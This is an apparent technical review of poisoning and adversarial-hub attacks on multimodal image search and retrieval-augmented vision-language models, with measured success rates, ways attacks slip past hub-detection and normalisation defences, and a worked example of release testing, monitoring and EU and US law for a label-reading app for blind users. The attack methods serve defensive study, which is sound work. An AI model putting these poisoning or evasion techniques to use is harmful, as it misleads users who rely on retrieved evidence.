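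The genuine photographs rank below the planted ones because their similarity to any text is so low. Real encoders have this weakness too. In ImageBind, Meta's encoder for text, images and sound, Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.311 between a picture and its own caption. Their altered pictures averaged 0.392 across all the captions.

An embedding that pointed exactly at *c* would have had an average cosine of 0.454 with the queries. The highest possible average is the length of *c*, which is roughly the square root of the average cosine between two queries. For ImageBind that cosine is 0.219, and its square root is 0.47. The attack therefore works better when the queries resemble one another.

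### How often the hubs came first

Zhang and colleagues made each hub from 100 random captions, limiting pixel changes to 16/255. They then added it to the 5,000 pictures and ran all 25,000 queries. With ImageBind, a hub ranked first for 21,136 queries on average, about 200 times as many as the natural hub that ranked first most often. The table gives averages over 100 hubs for each encoder. They tested two designs of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

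| Encoder | Hub ranked first | Hub in the first ten | Correct picture first, before → after | Correct picture in the first ten, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 99.0% | 48.4% → 10.9% | 81.0% → 79.8% |
| OpenCLIP (ViT) | 84.4% | 98.9% | 48.5% → 11.3% | 81.1% → 79.9% |
| OpenCLIP (ResNet-50) | 97.6% | 99.7% | 28.3% → 1.4% | 64.1% → 62.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 87.5% | 18.8% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.3% |

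The last column barely changes because a hub pushes every other result down by only one place. An operator who tracks recall@10 could easily miss the attack. A shopper would see one irrelevant advertisement above the usual results, but a system that uses only the top result would nearly always get the advertisement.

The attacker needs a fair idea of what people search for, but not a large sample of their queries. Using more than 100 queries hardly helped. Hubs built from COCO captions came first in 85% of searches, compared with 36% for hubs built from captions of video clips and 5% for hubs built from descriptions of birds.

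Searching with a photograph is harder to attack than searching with words, because models rate photographs as more similar to one another than to text, so genuine matches score higher. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, a planted hub image made for OpenCLIP (ViT) ranked first for only 4.1% of query photographs, though it ranked in the top ten for 90.7%.

The researchers also attacked a sample image search published by Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings. The search uses Pinecone's own variant of CLIP, but the researchers made their hubs with a public version. In tests with the same bird photographs, a hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. A randomly chosen picture would rank in the top five of 200 about 2.5% of the time, so the attack worked on an encoder the researchers had not seen.

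None of these collections had more than 5,000 pictures. In a catalogue of a million, more genuine pictures would match each query closely, so a hub should rank first less often, though how much less is unknown.

### When the attacker doesn't have the encoder

An attack on an unknown encoder works well only if that encoder resembles one the attacker has. Zhang and colleagues made hubs using three of four encoders and tested the hubs on the fourth, repeating this for each encoder. The hubs ranked first for 76.9% of queries on ImageBind and 76.2% on OpenCLIP (ViT), but for only 0.2% on AudioCLIP and 0.1% on OpenCLIP (ResNet-50). ImageBind took its image encoder from OpenCLIP (ViT), so in both successful tests the attacker already had a very similar encoder.

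An attacker can also send pictures to the target encoder and gradually improve them using the embeddings it returns. After 100,000 attempts, the resulting hubs ranked first for at most 5% of queries and in the top ten for 15–23%. An operator can limit this attack by restricting outsiders' access to embeddings.

However, many systems use the same encoder, so an attacker could often guess which one a system uses. Keeping the encoder secret gives little protection unless the encoder is also uncommon.

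### Hubs aimed at one topic

Search engineers already have ways to suppress natural hubs. One of them, Querybank Normalisation, compares every image with a bank of typical queries. If an image came first for any of those queries, its score in later searches becomes

$$s'(q,v)=\frac{e^{\beta s(q,v)}}{\sum_{b\,\in\,\text{bank}}e^{\beta s(b,v)}}$$

where *s* is cosine similarity and β sets the strength of the correction. In practice, the sum covers only the queries in the bank that are most similar to the image. An image that resembles many typical queries has a large denominator, so its score falls. In Zhang and colleagues' test with ImageBind, this cut the share of searches in which a general hub came first from 85.1% to zero, and correct pictures came first slightly more often than before the attack.

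It worked much less well on hubs that Zhang and colleagues built from queries about a single topic, using either captions that shared a word or clusters of similar captions.

| Hub | Came first on its own topic | Came first on all queries | Came first on its own topic, with the remedy | Came first on all queries, with the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared word | 28.6% | 0.2% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
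| Cluster of similar captions | 100.0% | 8.6% | 95.3% | 0.1% |

A bank of typical queries contains few on any one topic, so a hub for that topic has a small denominator and keeps its high score. The remedy even helped the attacker by removing the cluster hubs from nearly all unrelated searches, where someone might have noticed them, while leaving them in the searches the attacker targeted.

The remedy also takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to update the calculations whenever the collection changes. If the operator updates them once a day, a new hub can work for up to a day. A faster variant still let general hubs into the first ten results for 45% of queries, compared with 12% for the full version.

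### Planting evidence that a model will believe

In multimodal RAG, getting the search to return a planted item is only half of the attack, because the VLM also has to answer from it. If *r* is the chance that the search returns the item and *b* is the chance that the model then gives the attacker's answer, the attack succeeds with probability

$$P=r\times b$$

Four studies measure both steps, with different assumptions about the attacker. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*, planted one false picture and caption for each question, such as a generated picture that showed a singer in a white dress when she had worn a black one. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, planted five pictures with false text for each question.

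Many systems write their own captions and ignore text supplied by the uploader, so newer attacks use only the picture. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) used an AI image editor to change one detail, such as a colour, in a genuine picture. *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) altered the pixels of pictures unrelated to the question so that the search returned them instead of the right evidence.

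| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know | Items in the collection | Search returned a planted item | Attack succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MM-PoisonRAG, without the encoder | One picture and caption per question | The question | Hundreds to a few thousand | 36–69% | 15–46% |
| MM-PoisonRAG, with the encoder | The same | The question and the encoder | The same | 52–99.8% | 19–57% |
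| Poisoned-MRAG | Five pictures with text per question | The question and the picture the user will send with it; for one version, also the encoder | 335,135 or 481,782 | 95–100% | 86–98% |
| Vis-Poison | One picture per question | The question | About 30,000 | 57–88% | 40–65% |
| FAIRP, one question | Three pictures per question | The question and its picture, the encoder and the captioning model | 481,782 | At least 78% | 78% |
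| FAIRP, one category | Three pictures per category | Typical questions, the encoder and the captioning model | 481,782 | At least 52% | 52% |

The first three attacks succeed if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. FAIRP succeeds if the search returns a planted picture and the model gives any wrong answer, so its retrieval rates are minimums.

Poisoned-MRAG succeeded most often because its attacker had the most control. The attacker planted five items for each question, each beginning with the user's exact question, and the model read three items. In the simpler version of the attack, the planted picture was the one the user would send. An attacker can rarely predict a private photograph, so the 98% success rate applies mainly to questions about familiar pictures. Liu and colleagues tested only 50 questions on each collection, using models from 2024.

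MM-PoisonRAG shows how different *r* and *b* can be. On WebQA, a benchmark of questions about web pictures, the version of the attack with access to the encoder got its item returned up to 99.8% of the time, but the models gave the attacker's answer at most 23% of the time. Ha and colleagues point out that the models read two items for each WebQA question, so a genuine one could correct the false one. The models also answered only 21–26% of these questions correctly before the attack.

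Ha and colleagues also planted hubs, each a picture made from random noise and captioned as always relevant. Five copies reduced the share of searches that found the right item to 1.6% on one benchmark and zero on the other. They built the hub from all the test questions, so the result is less realistic than that of Zhang and colleagues' test, which used 100 of them.

### Why a small edit can fool a model that knows the answer

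The Vis-Poison attack requires no access to any part of the system. The attacker starts with a picture that supports the correct answer to a question. One model writes an editing instruction, an image editor carries it out, and another model checks that the edited picture supports the wrong answer.

If someone edits only the feet in a picture of a rooster, a search will still find the picture because the rest of it is unchanged. Captions rarely mention a rooster's feet, so the edit won't affect a search that uses captions. But if a user asks how many toes a rooster has, the model's answer depends on the feet, so the edit can make it wrong.

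When Liang and colleagues showed the edited pictures directly to six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models gave the attacker's answer 70% of the time on average. Multiplying this by the retrieval rates of 57–88% gives 40–62%, close to the measured range. Changes to colour worked 87% of the time, and changes to the number of objects worked 58% of the time.

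When the models had answered a question correctly without any picture, the edited picture changed their answer to the attacker's 62% of the time. Telling a model to trust its own knowledge instead would have a serious drawback, because the model would also discount genuine pictures, which raised accuracy from 49% to 84%.

The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers added the edited pictures to general photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, so a picture of a rare bird probably had little competition from genuine pictures of that bird. They also left out the 27% of edits that failed the check. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate to roughly 29–48%, although a real attacker could try again.

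FAIRP fills the search results with useless evidence rather than support for a false answer, and the model then guesses or gives up. Its 78% success rate covers only questions that the model got wrong without a search and right with an unattacked one. Across all questions, the search raised average accuracy from 17.4% to 30.4%, and the attack brought it back down to about 17.2%.

The attack needed enough planted pictures to displace the real evidence. In one configuration, a single planted picture was always among the three results passed to the model, but the attack succeeded only 23% of the time. With three planted pictures, it succeeded 95% of the time.

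### Which defences have evidence behind them

| Defence | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Accepting items only from trusted contributors | Proposed; one calculation for text collections |
| Screening items before they become searchable | Tested on text only |
| Counting how often the search returns each item | Tested on images and text |
| Writing captions in-house | Tested; stops older attacks but not Vis-Poison or FAIRP |
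| Looking for signs of tampering in pictures or captions | Tested; misses most planted items |
| Requiring two different encoders to agree | Untested, with indirect evidence in favour |
| Tracing a picture to its source | Proposed |
| Showing users the retrieved evidence | Proposed |

Pathak and Sharma (2026) calculated in *When Global Gating Is Enough* that an operator who rejected everything from untrusted sources would already have to trust 99% of honest sources to keep wrongful rejections to 1%. Restrictions should also cover existing items, because the attack in *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) changes only the text attached to an image.

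Pathak and Sharma's alternative is to score each new item before anyone can find it. The operator keeps a set of *M* sample queries and records τⱼ, the similarity of the item in tenth place for query *j*. A new item *d* gets the score

$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\,d\cdot q_j>\tau_j\,\big]$$

which is the share of sample queries for which it would enter the first ten results. If the score is too high, the item waits for a person to review it. With 100,000 documents and 5,571 sample queries, the limit was about four queries.

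At that limit, the check caught every hub whose embedding the attacker could set freely, and an average of 91% of those the attacker had to build from actual words. It also wrongly held back 1.2% of ordinary documents and 86% of natural hubs, which it can't distinguish from planted ones. The check added only about 3% to document processing time. Anyone running an image search would have to set a limit and measure error rates for their own system.

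### Counting how often each item comes up

An operator can also scan items that are already in the collection. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present an open-source tool from Cisco, a networking company, that runs sample queries and counts how often each item appears. It gives extra weight to high positions and then compares each item's rate *h* with the rest:

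$$z=\frac{h-\text{median}}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance between the items' rates and the median rate. A few extreme hubs hardly affect either median, but they could raise an ordinary average so much that the tool would miss them. The tool also checks whether an item appears for many unrelated topics, which is normal for a hub but not for a popular picture of a horse.

On test collections that included COCO and a set of food photographs, the tool found 90% of planted hubs when it could flag 0.2% of items, and all of them at 0.4%. In a catalogue of a million pictures, the operator would have to review 2,000 or 4,000 pictures at those limits. Planted hubs can still do harm between scans, so the operator should scan often or also screen new uploads.

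Topic hubs are harder to find by counting how often each image appears across all searches. In the COCO test, an average image reached the first ten results for 0.2% of queries, while Zhang and colleagues' shared-word hubs did so for 0.7%, or three and a half times as often. Pathak and Sharma's limit was seven times the average for their collection, so these hubs could fall below a similar limit.

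Counting each topic separately should expose these hubs, because they reached the first ten results for 62% of queries on their own topic. Habler and colleagues report that scanning by topic found all the targeted hubs that their overall scan had missed. Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from scanning by topic in text collections, where a document that ranked highly throughout one topic also ranked highly elsewhere. The COCO results suggest that image searches are different, so their operators should count by topic.

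No method that counts how often images appear in search results will reliably find one planted to target a single question. A Vis-Poison picture of a bird, for example, may appear only when someone asks about that bird, just as an ordinary picture would.

### Comparing two encoders

FAIRP's altered pictures mostly failed when Ju and colleagues tested them on a search that used a different encoder. At least one altered picture reached the top three results for only 3% of queries. Zhang and colleagues' hubs also failed on encoders unlike the ones used to make them. An operator could therefore run two very different encoders and return only the images that both rank highly, though this would take more computing and probably lose some matches.

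None of these studies tested the use of two encoders as a defence. An attacker who knew both encoders could optimise a picture for both at once, as Zhang and colleagues did with sets of three encoders. ImageBind and OpenCLIP (ViT) would be a poor pair because they share an image encoder.

A second encoder offers little protection against pictures that really resemble what the user asked for. Three different encoders ranked the Vis-Poison pictures first for 67–84% of questions in the larger COCO collection. MM-PoisonRAG's pictures, made for CLIP, also worked on OpenCLIP and SigLIP.

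### Checking pictures and their sources

Writing captions in-house instead of using the uploader's text is an easy precaution. When Ju and colleagues ran older attacks on a system that did this, the success rate was only 2.3%. The two newer attacks still work against such a system, but they are harder to carry out.

Automatic checks for tampering have done badly. Ha and colleagues set two detectors to flag 5% of honest items. One looked for captions that didn't match their pictures, and it caught none of the planted items because the attackers had made each picture and caption match. The other looked for odd wording and altered pixels. It caught 7–10% of the items aimed at single questions and 3–4% of the hubs, so it flagged hubs less often than honest items.

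TruFor, a forensic program, flagged 3.9% of the pictures edited in the Vis-Poison attack. Checking their captions, partly by looking up facts on the web, flagged 22.8%. When the model was given three pictures instead of one, it gave the attacker's answer 63% of the time, down from 71%.

Liu and colleagues tried several defences against Poisoned-MRAG, and the effective ones had drawbacks. Cleaning every picture with a generative model cut the success of the attack's altered-pixel version by 66 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack. Cleaning 335,135 pictures took 23 hours on four data-centre graphics cards. Deleting exact copies of pictures cut the success of the version that reuses the user's own picture from 98% to 54% on one collection and from 96% to 78% on the other, but an attacker could avoid that check by changing one pixel in each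 copy.

Tracing a picture to its source may work better against edits, though none of these studies tried it. A Vis-Poison picture is an edited version of a genuine one, so the operator could look for near-copies from a publisher or archive and compare the part the question is about. Checking every picture this way would be too slow, but it would be reasonable for answers about medicines or disputed news events. It won't help if the original was never public.

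### Showing users the evidence

A system can also show the retrieved pictures beside its answer, with the name of whoever supplied them. This should help most against hubs and FAIRP, because the planted pictures have nothing to do with the question. A sighted user who asks about a plant and sees a photograph of a bridge has reason to doubt the answer. The system could also use a VLM to check whether each picture is relevant before answering from it. Ju and colleagues recommend this kind of check but didn't test one.

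Showing the user the picture could do harm if it has been edited. A user who asks about the colour of a bird's beak, for example, might see a convincing photograph with the wrong colour and become more confident in the false answer. For blind and low-vision (BLV) users, hearing the supplier's name with the answer is more useful than the photograph. The phrase "according to a photograph from an unknown seller" at least gives them a reason to check.

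A developer could test the display in the same way as a confidence cue. The test needs edited pictures as well as irrelevant and genuine ones, because a display that helps people spot irrelevant pictures may also make them trust edited ones more.

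## Deciding whether to release the system, and watching it afterwards

Before testing, a developer should decide how well the system must perform each task for that task to be released. For example, a hypothetical phone app reads household and medicine labels for blind and low-vision people. The user photographs a package, and a vision-language model (VLM) reads the label. For medicines, the app also scans the barcode and compares the VLM's reading with a pharmacy database.

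Release is better decided task by task, because an app that identifies soup tins reliably may still read out the wrong dose of a medicine. The table uses the earlier cost formula to set a limit for each task, allowing $0.10 of expected harm per use. All the costs and shares are invented.

| Task | Average cost of an unnoticed error | Share of errors unnoticed | Highest error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
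| Naming a food or cleaning product | $4 | 50% | 5% |
| Reading cooking times and expiry dates | $10 | 50% | 2% |
| Reading a medicine's name and strength, with the barcode check | $2,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Reading the dose on a pharmacist's label | $2,000 | 50% | 0.01% |

The limit for doses is the strictest because the barcode doesn't contain the doctor's instructions, so the app has nothing to compare its reading with.

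### How many answers the test needs

If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding at most *k* errors in *n* independent answers is

$$P(X\le k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}e^i(1-e)^{n-i}$$

The developer sets *e* to the highest permitted error rate and chooses *n*, the number of answers tested, so that an app with that error rate has a 5% chance of passing. An app with a higher error rate then has less than a 5% chance. If the test allows no errors, *n* is about 3/*e*, which is 600 answers for medicine names and 30,000 for doses.

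A test that allows no errors would also fail many good apps. An app with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit for medicine names, would fail the 600-answer test 45% of the time. A test that allows up to three errors in 1,550 answers protects users equally well, and the same app would pass it 93% of the time.

The answers aren't fully independent, because one person's photographs tend to share the same faults. If each person contributes five answers and the correlation ρ is 0.1, the earlier correction multiplies the required sample size by 1.4. The medicine test then needs about 2,170 answers from 430 people and can allow four errors. If the app declines one photograph in five, they must take about 2,700 photographs. The developer also needs to set a minimum answer rate, since an app that declined every photograph would make no errors.

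The 0.5% limit applies to the VLM's reading before the barcode check. The 1% figure already accounts for the check and needs its own test. The developer could run the check on 300 wrong readings, such as the right medicine at the wrong strength. If it catches all 300, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of wrong readings.

Here are some invented results, with every sample enlarged by the same 1.4:

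| Task | Answers tested | Errors allowed | Errors found | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product names | 480 | 14 | 9 | Release |
| Cooking times and expiry dates | 740 | 7 | 12 | Hold back |
| Medicine names and strengths | 2,170 | 4 | 2 | Release with the barcode check |
| Doses | None | – | – | Pass to a person |

The error rate for cooking times and dates was 1.6%, below the 2% limit, but the true rate could plausibly be almost 3%. The developer could make the app decline more doubtful photographs and then test it again on new ones. The developer should record every test, because an app whose true error rate is exactly 2% has a 5% chance of passing one test by luck and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

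### Tasks the app should refuse or pass on

Questions about doses go to a person because a test with 42,000 answers (30,000 times 1.4) isn't realistic before launch. The app should also refuse to identify loose tablets, which have no barcode and little text. It can read out a nut warning it finds, but it shouldn't tell anyone that a food is free of nuts, because the warning may be on another side of the packet. A pharmacist should answer questions about whether someone can take two medicines together.

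Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers set realistic expectations so that users don't rely too heavily on AI for medical information. They also recommend against censoring descriptions without the user's consent. The app can follow both recommendations by explaining each refusal ("I can't read doses reliably enough") and immediately offering an alternative.

The barcode check will cause refusals too. One participant in their survey complained that a barcode reader sometimes didn't recognise packages from discount shops such as Aldi. The developer should compare refusal rates between shops and brands, since an app with few errors could still be nearly useless to people who buy cheaper products.

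### Matching the tampering tests to the app

Most of the app's pictures come straight from the user's camera, so the package is more exposed to tampering than the image file.

| What an attacker could change | Test or precaution |
| --- | --- |
| The package, with a sticker, a printed patch or an instruction addressed to an AI system | Print examples, attach them to real packages and photograph them with ordinary phones |
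| A picture that the user imports, such as one from a pharmacy's website | Refuse to read medicines from imported pictures, or test with altered files |
| The barcode or the product database | Cover a barcode with one from another medicine; accept medicine records only from manufacturers and pharmacies |
| The VLM's training data or weights | Check the origin and checksum of the file and test for backdoors, or ask the provider of a commercial model |

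If a patch fools only the VLM, the VLM's answer should conflict with the barcode, and the app would then decline to answer. Someone who also replaces the barcode could defeat both checks, so the test should include a patch and a replaced barcode together.

The average success rate across patches is a poor basis for the release decision, because a real attacker will use the best patch available. The developer could instead set a rule in advance, for instance that the medicine feature stays off if any patch gets a wrong name past the barcode check in three of ten photographs.

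### Labelling, human help and warnings

Users should know when a machine wrote a description. In an app that always uses AI, a short notice at the start may be enough. On a website where people may have written some of the descriptions, each machine-written one needs its own label.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, requires providers of systems that generate text to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones. The Act exempts systems that don't substantially alter the input, which might cover an exact transcription of a label but probably not a description of a photograph. The mark helps a blind user only if their screen reader announces it.

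A website should never let a VLM overwrite alt text written by a person. The writer may have known that a photograph shows a clinic's new entrance, while a VLM might describe only a glass door. The site should store the original image, the human text and the machine text separately, along with the model version and date, so that an editor can restore the earlier description. The label app can keep the user's photographs on the phone for the same purpose.

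Be My Eyes shows how human help can work alongside AI, since users can get an AI description or tap a button to reach a sighted volunteer by live video. *When Help Makes Things Up* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in March the company announced it had passed one million blind and low-vision users and ten million volunteers.

A volunteer can ask the user to turn the bottle or move it into better light, but isn't a pharmacist and may misread small print. The call also reveals the user's medicine to a stranger. The invented app could therefore connect users to a volunteer for questions about cooking times and to their own pharmacy for questions about doses. The developer should measure how long people wait, including at night, because someone who can't reach anybody may ask another app instead.

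Warnings are the weakest of these controls. Participants in the Maryland study asked Be My AI where things were despite its warning not to use it as a mobility aid. People often have no convenient alternative, and a warning that accompanies every answer doesn't help them tell which answers are doubtful.

The developer shouldn't count on a warning to reduce harm unless a test has shown that it changes what users do. If the app is safe enough to release only when everyone obeys the warning, the developer should remove the task the warning covers.

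### Finding errors that users can't see

Suppose the app names 100,000 products in a month and gets 2% of them wrong. If users notice half of those 2,000 errors and report one in 20 of the errors they notice, the developer receives 50 reports. Dividing reports by answers would give an error rate of 0.05%, a fortieth of the true figure. If an update then made the errors more plausible, so that users noticed only a quarter of them, the reports would fall to 25 and the app would seem to have improved.

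Reports are still valuable for finding new kinds of error. The app should let users report an answer by voice and attach the photograph, without asking them to explain what was wrong, because even a remark like "The tablets taste different" could be important.

Two other sources of information don't depend on users noticing anything. One is the number of conflicts between the VLM and the barcode. A sudden rise suggests a fault in either the model or the database. The other is the set of questions passed to a pharmacist. With the user's consent, the app can record its reading of the dose without announcing it and compare it with the pharmacist's answer. Over time, this could supply the tens of thousands of readings needed to decide whether to let the app announce doses.

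The developer should also have sighted reviewers check a random sample. Suppose they check 300 medicine readings a month and raise an alarm if they find two or more errors. At the normal error rate of 0.1%, they would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the rate rose to 1%, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase within a month. If it rose only to the 0.5% limit, the chance would be 44% in the first month and 83% within three months.

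These reviews conflict with a main reason people use the app, which is to avoid showing private material to another person. The app should ask permission for each photo and hide names and addresses before the photo leaves the phone. Reviewers should be unable to save it, and the developer should delete it after a fixed period. Hanuschock and Silverman also recommend keeping sensitive material out of training data by default.

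People who refuse permission may have different medicines from those who agree, so the sample could still be biased. To check this, the developer could send volunteers empty medicine boxes with labels for fictitious patients to photograph at home. The reviewers would know what was printed on each label, and nobody would have to reveal a prescription.

Comparing error rates between groups may require sensitive information, such as people's health or ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows developers to process such data to detect and correct serious bias, but only if they can't do so with other data, including synthetic data. They can't give other parties access to the sensitive data, which could rule out an outside auditor, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The regulation's permission doesn't cover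 routine checks for misread labels, so developers need consent or another basis in data protection law for those checks.

### Retesting updates and withdrawing wrong answers

A new model has to pass the release test again, even if it scores better on public benchmarks. The developer should run the old and new versions on the same photographs and look at the labels that only the new one gets wrong. Two versions can each make two errors in 2,170 readings, but if the new version's errors are both tenfold mistakes in strength, it is more dangerous. The developer also needs to reset the confidence threshold, because a score of 90% from the new model may not mean the same as 90% from the old one.

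If the app uses a commercial model, running the same 100 photographs through it every day would reveal a large unannounced change. The developer should also release planned updates to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready to restore.

Some wrong answers keep doing harm after the developer fixes the cause. Suppose someone corrupts a database record so that the barcode for 400 mg tablets returns 200 mg. Correcting the record protects the next user, but people who already heard the wrong strength may have written it on the bottle in braille.

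To notify users who received a wrong answer, the app needs a history of its answers that includes the model version and database record used for each. This history can stay on the phone. The developer publishes a list of faulty records and model versions, and each phone checks its history against the list. The notice should identify the package and the wrong answer, and tell the user to contact a pharmacist before taking any more.

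Website operators have to withdraw faulty alt text, including copies in search indexes and in data they have set aside for training. If they kept the human-written text, they can restore it. Otherwise, it is usually better to remove the false description and label the image as undescribed until a person can write a new one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the closest legal equivalent to the tests in this example. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lifetime. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and tampering with pre-trained components.

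The article sets no maximum error rate, so a developer still has to justify one. Its general requirement that systems resist outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities probably covers images planted in a search collection, though the article doesn't mention them.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways, the first of which is having a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Ordinary product search, alt text and checking news photographs for the public don't seem to fit any of these.

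The second way a system can count as high-risk is through product-safety law. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* explains that most medical devices in class IIa or above qualify. A tool that drafts radiology reports is therefore likely to be high-risk.

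The invented label app is harder to classify. The legal definition of a medical device, given in guidance hosted by the European Commission, includes software intended for "compensation for, an injury or disability". An app for blind people could fit that definition, but to fall under Article 15 it would also need to be in a class that requires outside assessment. A general reading aid may well not be in such a class, while an app that its developer advertises for managing doses is more likely to be. The same VLM could therefore fall under Article 15 in one app but not in another, even if people use both to read medicine labels.

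The July amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A function intended solely for "user assistance" no longer counts as a safety function, but a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger someone's health. For example, a label reader built into a pill dispenser still qualifies if a misreading could release the wrong tablets, even if the manufacturer calls it user assistance.

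The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union attributed the postponement to delays in preparing standards and national authorities. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the VLM would probably count as a significant change, so a developer planning to do so shouldn't rely on the exemption.

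By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance, with a voluntary template, on monitoring high-risk systems after release. The company that supplies the underlying VLM may have separate duties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses the duties in Article 55 of the Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### Whether machine-written alt text meets accessibility law

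The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to services such as online shops, consumer banking and e-books, with an exemption for very small service providers. An older EU directive covers the websites and apps of public bodies. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties doesn't affect either law.

US regulators have extended compliance dates for rules against disability discrimination. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) covers state and local governments. A document of the same title from the Department of Health and Human Services (2026) covers organisations that receive money from that department, such as many hospitals.

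| Who must comply in the US | Old date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State and local governments serving 50,000 people or more | April 24, 2026 | April 26, 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | April 26, 2027 | April 26, 2028 |
| Recipients of HHS funding with 15 or more employees | May 11, 2026 | May 11, 2027 |
| Recipients of HHS funding with fewer than 15 employees | May 10, 2027 | May 10, 2028 |

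The Justice Department's rule doesn't cover private businesses. They come under a different part of the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the Department has set no technical standard for websites under that part.

For state and local governments, the standard is version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) at level AA, which European public bodies also generally follow. WCAG requires most images to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". Machine-written alt text can comply if it is accurate and conveys what the image is for. A description of a bar chart that omits the figures a reader needs doesn't comply, though an automatic checker may pass the page because the chart has alt text.

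The Department of Justice gave the limits of AI as one reason for the delay, finding that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". Its explanation gives no measured error rate, so it is better evidence of the Department's view than of how well current models perform. A member of Congress had raised the same concern about scientific and technical material. Accessibility organisations opposed any delay, arguing that even complex learning technology can be made accessible, especially if designers plan for it from the start.

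The Department accepts that the extension may mean some disabled people have to request accessible versions of documents and wait for them. A city can't pass its duty on to a software supplier, because the rule also covers content that governments provide through contractors. If the city buys a tool that writes alt text, it needs someone to check the descriptions, starting with the forms, charts and instructions that residents have to act on.
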